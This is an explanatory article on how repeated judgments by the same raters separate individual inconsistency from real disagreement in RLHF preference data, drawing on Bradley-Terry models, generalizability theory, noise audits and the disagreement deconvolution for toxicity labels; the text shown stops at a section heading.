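# Repeated judgments in human feedback: separating a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters

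## What does a single label leave undetermined?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. People read a model's outputs and either score them or say which of two they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and can then score outputs that no person has seen. Further training adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the technique with much of the success of ChatGPT's release and describes it as one stage in today's longer training process. AI systems now supply some of the judgments, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive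 advantage.

Raters usually give one of two kinds of judgment. They may rate a single response, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). More often, they compare two responses to the same prompt on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Before training the reward model, developers commonly reduce the comparison to a single bit, which records which response the rater preferred but not how strongly.

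To turn wins and losses into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers X to Y at

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

Only the difference between the scores, the reward gap, affects the probability. A gap of zero means an even split, and a large gap means nearly all choices go to the response with the higher score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of the choices on a pair go to X, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

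In practice, a developer seldom has enough judgments of any one pair to calculate what percentage favor each response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each. The reward model has to combine information from similar pairs, and a 60–40 split among those pairs may come from differences between the pairs, between the people, or between one person's answers at different times.

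### Three ways to repeat a judgment

A few terms help distinguish these sources. A rater is a person who judges outputs. An item is what the rater judges, either one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt. An occasion is one sitting or moment at which a rater judges an item, and a repeat is a second or later judgment of the same item by the same rater. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two different raters give the same answer. Self-agreement is the share of repeats on which a rater gives the same answer as before. Researchers also call it intra-rater or test-retest agreement.

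"Several judgments" can mean any of three designs. If several raters judge one item, the results show how their votes split. If one rater judges several items, the results show that person's general habits, such as scoring low or favouring long answers. If one rater judges the same item more than once, the results show how often that person's answer changes.

Public datasets rarely combine these designs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for preference data that keep each rater's labels and found little. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 pairs, each "annotated twice by crowdworkers and twice by screened experts". The four labels on each pair come from four different people, so no rater judges the same pair twice. In the PRISM dataset, one participant rates each conversation, so no item has a second rater. HelpSteer2, as Jha describes it, contains averaged scores with no record of who gave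 them.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats because participants could send the same message more than once and get the same reply. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases. One rater had scored an exchange of "Hello" and a stock offer of help at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that answers like these may reflect no preference at all. A dataset with one label per item would have included only one of these scores, so the rater's inconsistency could not have been detected.

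Deliberate repeats are uncommon, although *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set in which ten raters judged response pairs again after three days. In natural language processing more broadly, a systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that 56 of the more than 80,000 publications in the field's main archive reported self-agreement, though most had no reason to. Over half of the 56 dealt with machine translation, and those that gave a reason for collecting repeats usually cited quality control. None of them treated a rater's inconsistency as information about the item.

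### One split, three populations

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Response X lists the steps, and response Y lists the same steps and explains the chemistry. A thousand raters each compare the two once, and 600 choose X. At least three different populations of raters could produce that vote.

In a uniform population, every rater picks X with probability 0.6 on every occasion. In a divided population, 60% of raters always pick X and 40% always pick Y. In a mixed population, raters differ from one another and also vary from one occasion to the next. Each has a primary choice, which is the answer they would give most often over many occasions if they didn't remember their earlier answers. The primary choice is X for 75% of these raters and Y for the other 25%, but on any one occasion every rater has a 30% chance, called the flip rate, of giving the answer that isn't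 their primary choice.

In the mixed population, three quarters of raters lean toward X and pick it with probability 0.7. The other quarter lean toward Y but still pick X with probability 0.3. A rater drawn at random therefore picks X with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as in the other two populations. Two different raters agree when both pick X or both pick Y, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in all three populations.

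The populations differ in self-agreement, the probability that a rater gives the same answer twice. In the uniform population, a rater's second answer is no more related to the first than another rater's answer would be, so self-agreement is also 0.52. In the divided population it is 1.00. In the mixed population, a rater gives the same answer twice by following the primary choice both times or flipping both times, so self-agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

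| | Uniform | Divided | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share for X | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Bradley-Terry reward gap | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Self-agreement | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Of 1,000 raters asked twice: X both times | 360 | 600 | 390 |
| One answer of each kind | 480 | 0 | 420 |
| Y both times | 160 | 400 | 190 |

Single answers from ten thousand raters would estimate the 0.60 more precisely, but they would not show which of the three populations the raters came from. Let p be a particular rater's probability of choosing X. Inter-rater agreement on the item depends only on the average of p across raters, while self-agreement equals inter-rater agreement plus twice the variance of p. That variance is 0 in the uniform population, 0.24 in the divided one and 0.03 in the mixed one, so the two agreement rates differ by 0, 0.48 and 0.06 respectively.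 Estimating the variance of p on a single item requires asking the same raters about it more than once.

The calculation assumes that raters answer afresh each time. Raters who remember an earlier answer and copy it will seem to have a settled opinion even if they don't, and enough of them would make a uniform population look mixed. The two populations are also hard to tell apart with only 100 repeats, because their self-agreement rates differ by just six percentage points and the standard error is about five.

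*Consistency is Key* gives a two-by-two guide to interpreting the two rates together. Low inter-rater agreement with high self-agreement suggests differing perspectives, as in the divided population. When both are low, the likely explanation is an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work. When both are high, the item is straightforward. The remaining combination, in which raters agree with one another but not with themselves, should be rare according to the paper, and the algebra above supports this. A variance cannot be negative, so apart from sampling error, the combination requires that raters' views shift between occasions. The guide is mostly a hypothesis. When two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels did not explain the agreement rates.

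### What the reward model sees

The Bradley-Terry model assigns all three populations the same gap because its only input is the vote. Its formula can also be derived from either source of a split. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a fixed personal bias to it, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which rater judges, so this describes a divided population with self-agreement of 1.00. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. They point out that the formula also follows from fixed scores and randomness in the act of comparing, which describes a uniform population. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence for either account.

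Sorting items by how much raters agree does not solve this problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares trained models' reward gaps across examples with different levels of inter-rater agreement, but the tablecloth pair would fall in the same agreement group whichever population had judged it.

Published agreement rates have the same ambiguity. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had the same split, about 84 in 100 votes would go to the more popular response. That split could arise because 16% of raters firmly preferred the other response, or because all raters shared a preference but each chose against it 16% of the time. Raters who judged the same comparison twice would agree with themselves 100% of the time in the first case and about 73%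 of the time in the second.

In Jha's comparison of experts with crowd workers, there were 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. On 9.2% of these pairs, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. That rate could arise without any lasting difference between the groups. Leaving ties aside, if all four raters picked the more popular response 82% of the time, the groups would choose opposite winners in about 9% of such pairs by chance alone. The groups may well differ, but two raters from each, answering once, are too few to show a lasting difference on any given pair.

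With many raters from each group, a researcher could compare the vote shares directly, without repeats. This works only for groups the researcher can name in advance. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that demographic categories explain only part of the disagreement between raters, and that the categories that matter change with the task. The 40% who want the chemistry explained may have nothing else in common.

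### Why the difference matters for training

A reward gap of 0.41 is a fair summary of the uniform population, where every rater leans slightly towards X. It fits nobody in the divided population, where 600 people would need a large gap in favour of X and 400 a large gap in favour of Y. The useful response there is to attend to the two groups, for example by letting users say how much explanation they want. In the mixed population, 75% of raters lean towards X, which a short formula can recover from the vote share and the flip rate. The vote understates that percentage, but a quarter of the raters still lean towards Y.

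Training can also magnify a small gap in scores. The usual objective, which OpenAI used in 2022, rewards high scores and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is the weight on that penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the model's original odds of producing X rather than Y by e^(gap/β). With a gap of about 0.41 and β of 0.1, even odds become roughly 58 to 1. Few people in the uniform population would mind, but in the divided population, 40% of people would almost never get the answer they always choose.

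For the uniform population, the size of the gap seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to pick out the better one. Inconsistent raters then do limited harm as long as the better response still wins most of the votes. The argument does not apply to the divided population, where no single ranking is correct for everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score also reflects an aggregation rule, which comes from how the developer sampled the comparisons and set up the model.

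Machine learning has two established ways to handle split votes, and either can go wrong here. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the older approach averages the labels and treats disagreement as noise. This would discard the settled view of 400 people in 1,000 in the divided population. The newer, "perspectivist" approach treats disagreement as information about the raters. In the uniform population, it would count 400 people as a minority who favour Y, although 240 of them would choose X if asked again. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, a distinction that cannot be made from data with only one answer per rater.

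## How is the variation in ratings split into its sources?

In the tablecloth example, the gap between self-agreement and inter-rater agreement measured how far raters' settled views differed on one item. A similar subtraction works for numerical ratings of many items, and it can also separate a rater's general harshness from their tastes. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement. It divides the total variance in a set of ratings into variance components, each from one source, such as the items or the raters.

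Generalizability theory extends classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus a single error. Lee and Harris (2025) write in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that the main limitation of classical test theory is that this one term combines all sources of error. Burt, Hoyt and others had applied analysis of variance to measurement problems since the 1930s, and Cronbach and colleagues gave the first comprehensive account of generalizability theory in 1972, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In a typical application, an exam measures students, and the choice of questions and examiners adds error. When people rate AI outputs, the responses correspond to the students and the raters to the examiners.

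### A model for one rating

Suppose raters score single responses from 1 to 5. The model writes the k-th rating that rater r gives item i as

X_irk = μ + a_i + b_r + c_ir + e_irk.

The grand mean μ is the average over all items and raters. The item effect a_i is the difference between the item's average over all raters and μ. The rater effect b_r is the rater's severity, a general tendency to score low or high. The rater-by-item interaction c_ir is the rater's stable liking or dislike of this item, beyond the item's average and the rater's severity. The residual e_irk is what remains, which changes from one repeat to the next.

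Suppose the grand mean is 3.4, and the answer that explains the chemistry of wine stains averages 0.6 above it. One rater scores 0.3 below average overall and dislikes long explanations, which takes another 0.5 off this answer. The rater's long-run average for it is 3.4 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 3.2. If the rater gives it a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday, the residuals are −0.2 and 0.8.

The model assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

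σ²(X) = σ²_i + σ²_r + σ²_ir + σ²_e.

Between-rater variation consists of severity and the interaction, σ²_r + σ²_ir. Within-rater variation is the residual, σ²_e.

### Estimating the components

Suppose ten raters each score the same 50 responses twice, which gives 1,000 ratings. Analysis of variance summarizes the ratings in four mean squares. Each is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary independently.

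| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 49 | 6.85 | σ²_e + 2σ²_ir + 20σ²_i | 0.30 |
| Raters | 9 | 10.85 | σ²_e + 2σ²_ir + 100σ²_r | 0.10 |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 441 | 0.85 | σ²_e + 2σ²_ir | 0.25 |
| Residual | 500 | 0.35 | σ²_e | 0.35 |

The expected mean square is the average value that the mean square would have over many repetitions of the study. The multipliers count ratings: 2 for each combination of rater and item (a cell), 20 for each item and 100 for each rater. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the equations for one rating per cell, and those in the table extend them to two. Setting each mean square equal to its expected value and solving from the bottom row up gives

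σ²_e = 0.35

σ²_ir = (0.85 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.25

σ²_r = (10.85 − 0.85) / 100 = 0.10

σ²_i = (6.85 − 0.85) / 20 = 0.30.

The components add up to 1.00, so they are also shares of the total variance.

The two scores in each cell give the residual variance. Their average squared difference is 0.70, and half of that, 0.35, is the variance of a single score around the rater's own long-run average for that item. The 50 item averages have a variance of 6.85/20 = 0.3425. Because each average covers ten raters and 20 ratings, this variance includes a tenth of the interaction variance (0.025) and a twentieth of the residual variance (0.0175). Subtracting both leaves 0.30 for the item component.

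The study estimates some components much more precisely than others. If the effects follow normal distributions, the 95% interval for the residual, which is estimated from 500 pairs of scores, is about 0.31 to 0.40. The interval for severity is much wider, about 0.04 to 0.35, because there are only ten raters.

These subtractions can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. If raters had no stable tastes, the interaction and residual mean squares would have the same expected value, and the interaction mean square would be smaller about half the time. For example, an interaction mean square of 0.33 and a residual mean square of 0.35 would give an estimated interaction variance of −0.01. According to NCME's module, analysts often set such estimates to zero, and a larger sample may resolve the problem. A large negative estimate is more worrying because it may mean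 that the model omits a source of variation.

### What one rating per cell hides

Without repeats, the study has no residual row. The other three expected mean squares become

items: (σ²_ir + σ²_e) + 10σ²_i

raters: (σ²_ir + σ²_e) + 50σ²_r

interaction: σ²_ir + σ²_e.

In the example, the expected mean squares would be 3.60 for items, 5.60 for raters and 0.60 for the interaction and residual together. The item and rater components are still 0.30 and 0.10, but the interaction and the residual now appear only as a sum. Ten perfectly consistent raters with strong individual tastes would have the same expected mean squares as ten inconsistent raters with no individual tastes. As with the tablecloth votes, more data of the same kind would not show how to divide the 0.60.

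Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same problem in benchmarks. A model that answers a question correctly on a single try may be unusually good at that question, or it may have been lucky. In the chapter's simulation, the estimated interaction was much too high with one trial per cell and approached the true value only as the number of trials grew.

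Without repeated judgments, researchers sometimes estimate a person's inconsistency by modelling that person's taste. In judgment analysis, they fit a regression that predicts one person's judgments from features of the cases, and treat the unexplained part as inconsistency. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study of 16 insurance managers who judged job candidates on 66 features. The regressions' predictions for new cases correlated with the managers' judgments at between 0.45 and 0.70, which leaves roughly half to four fifths of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance is inconsistency, but some may be a manager's stable reaction to a feature, or a combination of features, that the regression missed. A regression that predicted ratings of AI responses from their length and tone would have the same problem.

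### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every rater scores every item, while in a nested design, each item has its own raters or each rater has their own items. Nesting makes more of the components impossible to separate. For example, if a rater scores only one item, a low score could reflect the rater's severity or a dislike of that item. The table shows which components of the worked example each design could separate, assuming items are randomly assigned to raters.

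| Design | One rating per cell | Two ratings per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater has their own items | raters 0.10; items + interaction + residual 0.90 | raters 0.10; items + interaction 0.55; residual 0.35 |
| Each item has its own raters | items 0.30; raters + interaction + residual 0.70 | items 0.30; raters + interaction 0.35; residual 0.35 |
| Crossed | items 0.30; raters 0.10; interaction + residual 0.60 | items 0.30; raters 0.10; interaction 0.25; residual 0.35 |

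Much preference data, including the PRISM dataset, resembles the top left cell. With that design, 90% of the variance in the example has no identifiable source. Repeats isolate the residual in all three designs, so a developer who only wants to know how inconsistent raters are doesn't need every rater to score the same items. Separating taste from severity and from response quality does require raters to score the same items. Lee and Harris generally prefer crossed designs for estimating components, partly because the results also show what a nested design would have produced.

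### Mood, drift and other effects of the occasion

So far the model treats the two ratings in a cell as interchangeable. If raters give them in different sessions, the sessions may differ too. With o for the occasion, the fuller model is

X_iro = μ + a_i + b_r + c_ir + d_o + f_ro + g_io + e_iro.

The occasion effect d_o is a shift shared by all raters, such as everyone becoming stricter after seeing better responses. The rater-by-occasion effect f_ro is one rater's state that day, such as a bad mood that lowers all their scores. The item-by-occasion effect g_io is a change in how all raters score one item, as when an answer about current events goes out of date. With only one rating per session, even this model can't separate a rater's changed view of one item, such as tiring of a particular joke, from a slip. Huebner, Skar and Huang note the same problem in *Mixed Model Generalizability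 Theory*, where the highest-order interaction in their crossed design is confounded with the residual.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, estimated all seven components from real ratings. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to do so again a week later. They randomly assigned some participants to rate by their own taste and the rest to rate as other people would. The components for the own-taste group, with their shares of the total variance, were:

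| Source | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.460 (15.9%) | 1.179 (44.7%) |
| Raters | 0.380 (13.2%) | 0.260 (9.9%) |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 1.342 (46.5%) | 0.677 (25.7%) |
| Session | 0.011 (0.4%) | 0.008 (0.3%) |
| Rater-by-session | 0.034 (1.2%) | 0.030 (1.1%) |
| Item-by-session | 0.006 (0.2%) | 0.002 (0.1%) |
| Residual | 0.653 (22.6%) | 0.480 (18.2%) |

Two raters' scores for the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, which could easily be mistaken for noise. But raters' scores correlated with their own scores from the week before at 0.71 on average. A single session would have combined the interaction and the residual into one component of about 2.0, and the repeated ratings show that two thirds of it was stable taste. Some of that stability may be memory, since repeating remembered scores increases the interaction and reduces the residual.

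The session components are small here, but ignoring them would bias the estimated interaction. Among participants who rated faces as others would, the rater-by-session component was 0.116, or 4.1% of the variance. If an analyst applied the four-component model to those ratings without accounting for sessions, all three session components would inflate the residual mean square but not the interaction mean square. The estimated interaction would then be too low by half the sum of the session components, or about 0.06 on an interaction of 0.543. The estimate could be negative if session effects were larger and tastes weaker.

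The instructions seem to have affected the components as well. For artworks, the interaction was 1.342 and the residual 0.653 when participants rated by their own taste, compared with 0.967 and 0.789 when they rated for others. Asking people to judge on behalf of others may therefore suppress individual taste and make them less consistent. This is relevant to labelling projects that ask raters what a typical user would want. The evidence is weak, though, because Leder and colleagues did not report confidence intervals for the components or test the differences between them.

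### When mixed models replace the mean squares

The equations for the mean squares assume a balanced design, with the same number of ratings in every cell. Labelling data usually have gaps, and some raters do far more work than others. Analysts then use a mixed model, which treats the item, rater and interaction effects as random draws from distributions and estimates the variances of those distributions from all the ratings at once. The usual method is restricted maximum likelihood. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the four-component model is

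`rating ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|rater) + (1|item:rater)`

and the software adds the residual automatically.

On complete data the two methods normally agree. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 ratings by language models and got the same components from both methods to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. Ratings that are not missing at random can distort the estimates more, for instance if raters skip the responses they find hardest to judge.

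A mixed model needs repeated ratings to separate the rater-by-item interaction from the residual, but only for a random subset of rater-item pairs. A small subset gives an imprecise estimate. Restricted maximum likelihood, as implemented in lme4, also keeps variance estimates from going below zero. When the mean squares would give an interaction variance of −0.01, lme4 gives 0. An estimate of 0 therefore does not prove that raters have no individual tastes.

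Both methods treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, this is usually defensible when the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. The chapter also describes an alternative model, in which the underlying quality is continuous and cut points separate one category from the next. The choice between the two approaches matters most when scores cluster at one end of the scale. If a rater gives nearly every response a 5, the ratings reveal little about either the rater's taste or their inconsistency.

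### When the interaction is error and when it is signal

Which components count as error depends on what the ratings are for. If a developer wants to know the average opinion of each response across the population the raters come from, the item component is the signal. The interaction between rater and item is then error, because a different sample of raters would have different tastes.

If the ratings only have to rank the responses, what matters is relative error. For an average over n_r raters with n_k ratings each, its variance in a crossed design is

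σ²(δ) = σ²_ir / n_r + σ²_e / (n_r n_k).

When the same raters score every response, their severity doesn't affect the ranking, because a harsh panel lowers all the averages equally. Severity does matter when the score itself is used, as when a response must average at least 4 to pass. The variance of the error in the score, called absolute error, is σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²_r / n_r, where σ²(δ) is the variance of the relative error, which affects the ranking, and σ²_r / n_r is the part due to severity. When each response has its own raters, severity also affects the ranking, and the relative and absolute errors have the same variance.

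Each has a matching coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is σ²_i / (σ²_i + σ²(δ)), and the dependability coefficient puts σ²(Δ) in place of σ²(δ). For the worked example they are:

| | One rater, one rating | Ten raters, two ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error variance | 0.60 | 0.0425 |
| Absolute error variance | 0.70 | 0.0525 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Dependability coefficient | 0.30 | 0.85 |

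More ratings from the same person reduce only the residual variance. Even with unlimited repeats from a single rater, the interaction variance would still be 0.25, and the generalizability coefficient would be 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55.

Researchers more often report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that two ratings have in common. Two raters' scores for the same item share only the item effect, so their intraclass correlation in the example is 0.30, the same as the dependability coefficient for one rating. Some versions ignore differences in severity and give 0.30/0.90 = 0.33, the generalizability coefficient. Two scores by the same rater for the same item share everything except the residual, so their correlation is 0.65. The difference between 0.65 and 0.30 measures the between-rater variation, 0.35, as the gap between the agreement rates did for votes. If a paper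 reports "the intraclass correlation" without saying which ratings it compares, the figure could be any of these.

The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items differ. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies of grant review in which the correlation for a single reviewer was between 0.17 and 0.37. Values this low can occur because reviewers disagree a lot or because the applications are similar in quality. If the 50 responses in the worked example came from one strong model and the item component fell to 0.10, the correlation between two raters would drop from 0.30 to about 0.13 with no change in the raters' tastes or consistency.

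Now suppose the developer wants to predict what each person thinks, perhaps for an assistant that adapts to its user. The signal is then the rater's own long-run average for the item, which has a variance of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.65, and only the residual is error. One rating has a reliability of 0.65, and the average of two has 0.65/(0.65 + 0.175) = 0.79. This calculation counts severity as part of a person's opinion, which is debatable because a person who gives low scores may like the responses less or may just use the scale differently. Leder and colleagues therefore calculated the share of private taste both ways. Without severity it was 74% for artworks and 36% for faces, and with severity it was 79% and 44%.

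A developer may also care about one particular panel, such as ten in-house experts who will judge every future model. Psychometricians then call the raters fixed. As Huebner and colleagues explain, fixing a source of variation moves its interaction variance, divided by the number of levels (here ten raters), from the error to the signal. The signal variance becomes 0.30 + 0.025 = 0.325, the relative error variance falls to 0.0175, and the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.88 to 0.95. This higher coefficient comes from the same ratings and supports only a claim about what these ten people think. Calculating it also requires repeated ratings, because the fused 0.60 doesn't separate the interaction variance from the rest.

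In Kishore's simulation, five runs of the same model with the same prompt agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But the generalizability coefficient for one rating was only 0.74 when differences between models and between prompt wordings counted as error. Kishore also gave the AI raters a shared preference for long answers, and none of these checks detected it. A bias that all raters share becomes part of the item component, so it inflates the coefficients.

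### The same components under other names

In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is the closeness of results when the same operator measures the same object again under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of results when the operators, instruments or laboratories change. Manufacturers check both with gauge studies, which use a crossed design with repeats: several operators measure the same parts several times. The residual measures repeatability, and the operator and operator-by-part components together measure reproducibility. In the worked example, the repeatability and reproducibility variances are each 0.35. The ISO 5725 standard for comparing laboratories instead uses "reproducibility" for the sum of the between-laboratory and repeatability variances, which by analogy would be 0.70.

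A rater's second judgment a week later doesn't quite meet the conditions for repeatability, because too much time has passed. Metrologists use the term intermediate precision when the place and procedure stay the same but the measurements are further apart in time. They can remeasure a steel part immediately because the first reading doesn't influence the second, whereas a rater can remember their first judgment.

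Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use different terms in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments and call the total system noise. Level noise is the difference between judges in their average severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how they respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that changes from day to day. *Precision in the Face of Noise* summarizes the book's first split as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Doherty and colleagues quote the second, pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise². These types of noise are measured as standard deviations, so their squares correspond to variance components.

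| Component | Value | Gauge study | *Noise* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.30 | Differences between parts | Not noise |
| Raters | 0.10 | Reproducibility | Level noise² |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 0.25 | Reproducibility | Stable pattern noise² |
| Residual | 0.35 | Repeatability | Occasion noise² |

System noise² is 0.70, the same as the absolute error variance of one rating. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise. The corresponding share in the example is 30%, the part of the variance that comes from the items.

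Studies that borrow these terms don't always calculate the same quantities. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected one label per rater and item, so they could not separate occasion noise from stable patterns. They give two formulas for pattern noise, and neither estimates the rater-by-item interaction. The original formula is the standard deviation of the items' average labels, which mostly measures differences between items. As they point out, it gives 0.49 when all raters agree that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. The replacement measures how much the standard deviation of the labels on each item varies across items, so it would be zero if raters split evenly on every item.

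Hesselberg and colleagues analysed how far each score lay from the average for its application, regardless of direction. They attribute 3.1% of the variance in these distances to stable tendencies of reviewers. This is a share of the variance in disagreement, not in the scores themselves, so it does not measure level noise.

Doherty and colleagues object to calling stable patterns "noise". They prefer "judgment policy" because such differences "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion". The objection is weaker where judges are supposed to apply a common standard, as in criminal sentencing. But in the wine-stain example, some people want the chemistry and others don't, and there is no common standard by which either group is wrong.

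## How can noise be separated from disagreement when the judgment is a choice?

Variance components can also be calculated for choices if the analyst counts X as 1 and Y as 0. In the mixed population of the tablecloth example, the votes have a variance of 0.24, of which 0.03 comes from lasting differences between raters and 0.21 from raters' inconsistency. Most of the variance is noise, but these figures don't give the percentage of raters who prefer X. Estimating that percentage requires a model of how a single answer depends on a rater's preference. The simplest model assumes that every rater has a primary choice and sometimes gives the other answer by chance.

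### From changed answers to primary choices

Suppose all raters have the same flip rate f on an item, and each answer flips independently of the others. Someone who judges the item twice gives two different answers only if exactly one of them is a flip. The first answer is the only flip with probability f(1 − f), and so is the second. The self-disagreement rate r, which is the share of repeats on which the answer changes, is therefore

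r = 2f(1 − f).

It follows that 1 − 2r = 1 − 4f + 4f² = (1 − 2f)². Because the primary choice is the more common answer, f is below 0.5 and 1 − 2f is the positive square root. This gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

The flip rate is always more than half of r, because some raters flip both times and look consistent.

Now let p be the share of single answers that go to X, and q the share of raters whose primary choice is X. Votes for X come from raters who prefer X and don't flip, and from raters who prefer Y and do:

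p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = f + q(1 − 2f).

Solving for q gives the corrected share,

q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

In the mixed population, 42% of raters changed their answer. The square root of 1 − 0.84 is 0.4, so f is 0.3 and q is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The same steps give a q of 60% for the divided population, where nobody changed their answer, and 100% for the uniform population, where f is 0.4 and everyone's primary choice is X.

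The correction is equivalent to q − 0.5 = (p − 0.5)/√(1 − 2r). It always moves the share away from an even split, and further when raters are less consistent. When raters are less consistent, small errors in r also change the corrected share more. In the mixed population, an estimate of r from 100 repeats could easily be 0.05 too low or too high, which would give a corrected share of 70% or 91%. If the estimate were above 0.5 by chance, the formula would have no solution.

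### Toxic comments and the majority label

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) brought this calculation into machine learning in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Developers usually test a classifier for toxic comments or misinformation against the majority vote of several raters. Gordon and colleagues instead wanted to know what share of people would agree with the classifier, based on each person's primary choice (the "primary label") and ignoring slips. To extend the formula to K > 2 categories, they assume that a flip is equally likely to land on any of the other K − 1, so they replace f with f/(K − 1) in the numerator and 2f with Kf/(K − 1) in the denominator. They set negative shares to zero.

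Hardly any dataset has enough repeats to estimate a flip rate for each item, so Gordon and colleagues pool similar items. They tested this on the Jigsaw toxicity data, which contain 1.8 million online comments, each labeled by four to ten raters, and 100,696 repeats. They sorted the comments into 20 strata by the percentage of raters who called them toxic, and estimated one flip rate per stratum. Where 55% to 60% of raters had said "toxic", raters changed their answers on 29.1% of repeats, which gives a flip rate of about 0.18. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% "non-primary", but the procedure then discards the 18%, which leaves about 66% toxic. The average flip rate over the whole dataset was 0.122.

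For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues propose using singular value decomposition, as recommender systems do, to predict each rater's label from the labels of raters with similar records. If the predictions always matched the primary choice, the error rate would equal the flip rate. On the Jigsaw data, the error rate was 0.222 on held-out labels and 0.163 on the training labels. Gordon and colleagues recommend the training figure because it is closer to the 0.122 from repeats, but training error depends on how flexible the model is, so the closeness could be partly luck. On a second dataset, in which raters sorted web pages by how adult the content was, the method estimated a flip rate of 0.226, while repeats gave 0.054. The method has the same weakness as the regressions in judgment analysis, since it counts any stable opinion it can't predict as a flip.

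The corrected shares changed the classifiers' measured performance. Gordon and colleagues scored an "oracle" that always gives the majority label, using ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Against majority labels, the oracle scores 1.0 by construction, and the best published model scored 0.95. Against primary choices, the oracle scored 0.734. They describe this as a ceiling for any classifier, but a classifier with graded scores could exceed it by ranking comments more finely than the oracle's yes-or-no labels allow.

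Without correction, the oracle scored 0.697 against raters' individual labels, about 0.30 below a perfect score. Removing the estimated flips recovered only about 0.04 of that loss. If the flip rates are right, most of the loss comes from raters holding different views rather than from slips.

Gordon and colleagues could check their correction on a small part of the Jigsaw data, 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. They treated the rater's most common answer as the primary choice. Applied to one label per rater, the correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between scores on single labels and scores on these primary choices, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC. The estimated flip rate matched the repeated labels more closely. About 10.1% of answers differed from the rater's own most common one. The stratified estimate was 0.112, which would make about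 10% of answers differ from the majority if each rater gave exactly three.

### Choices between two profiles

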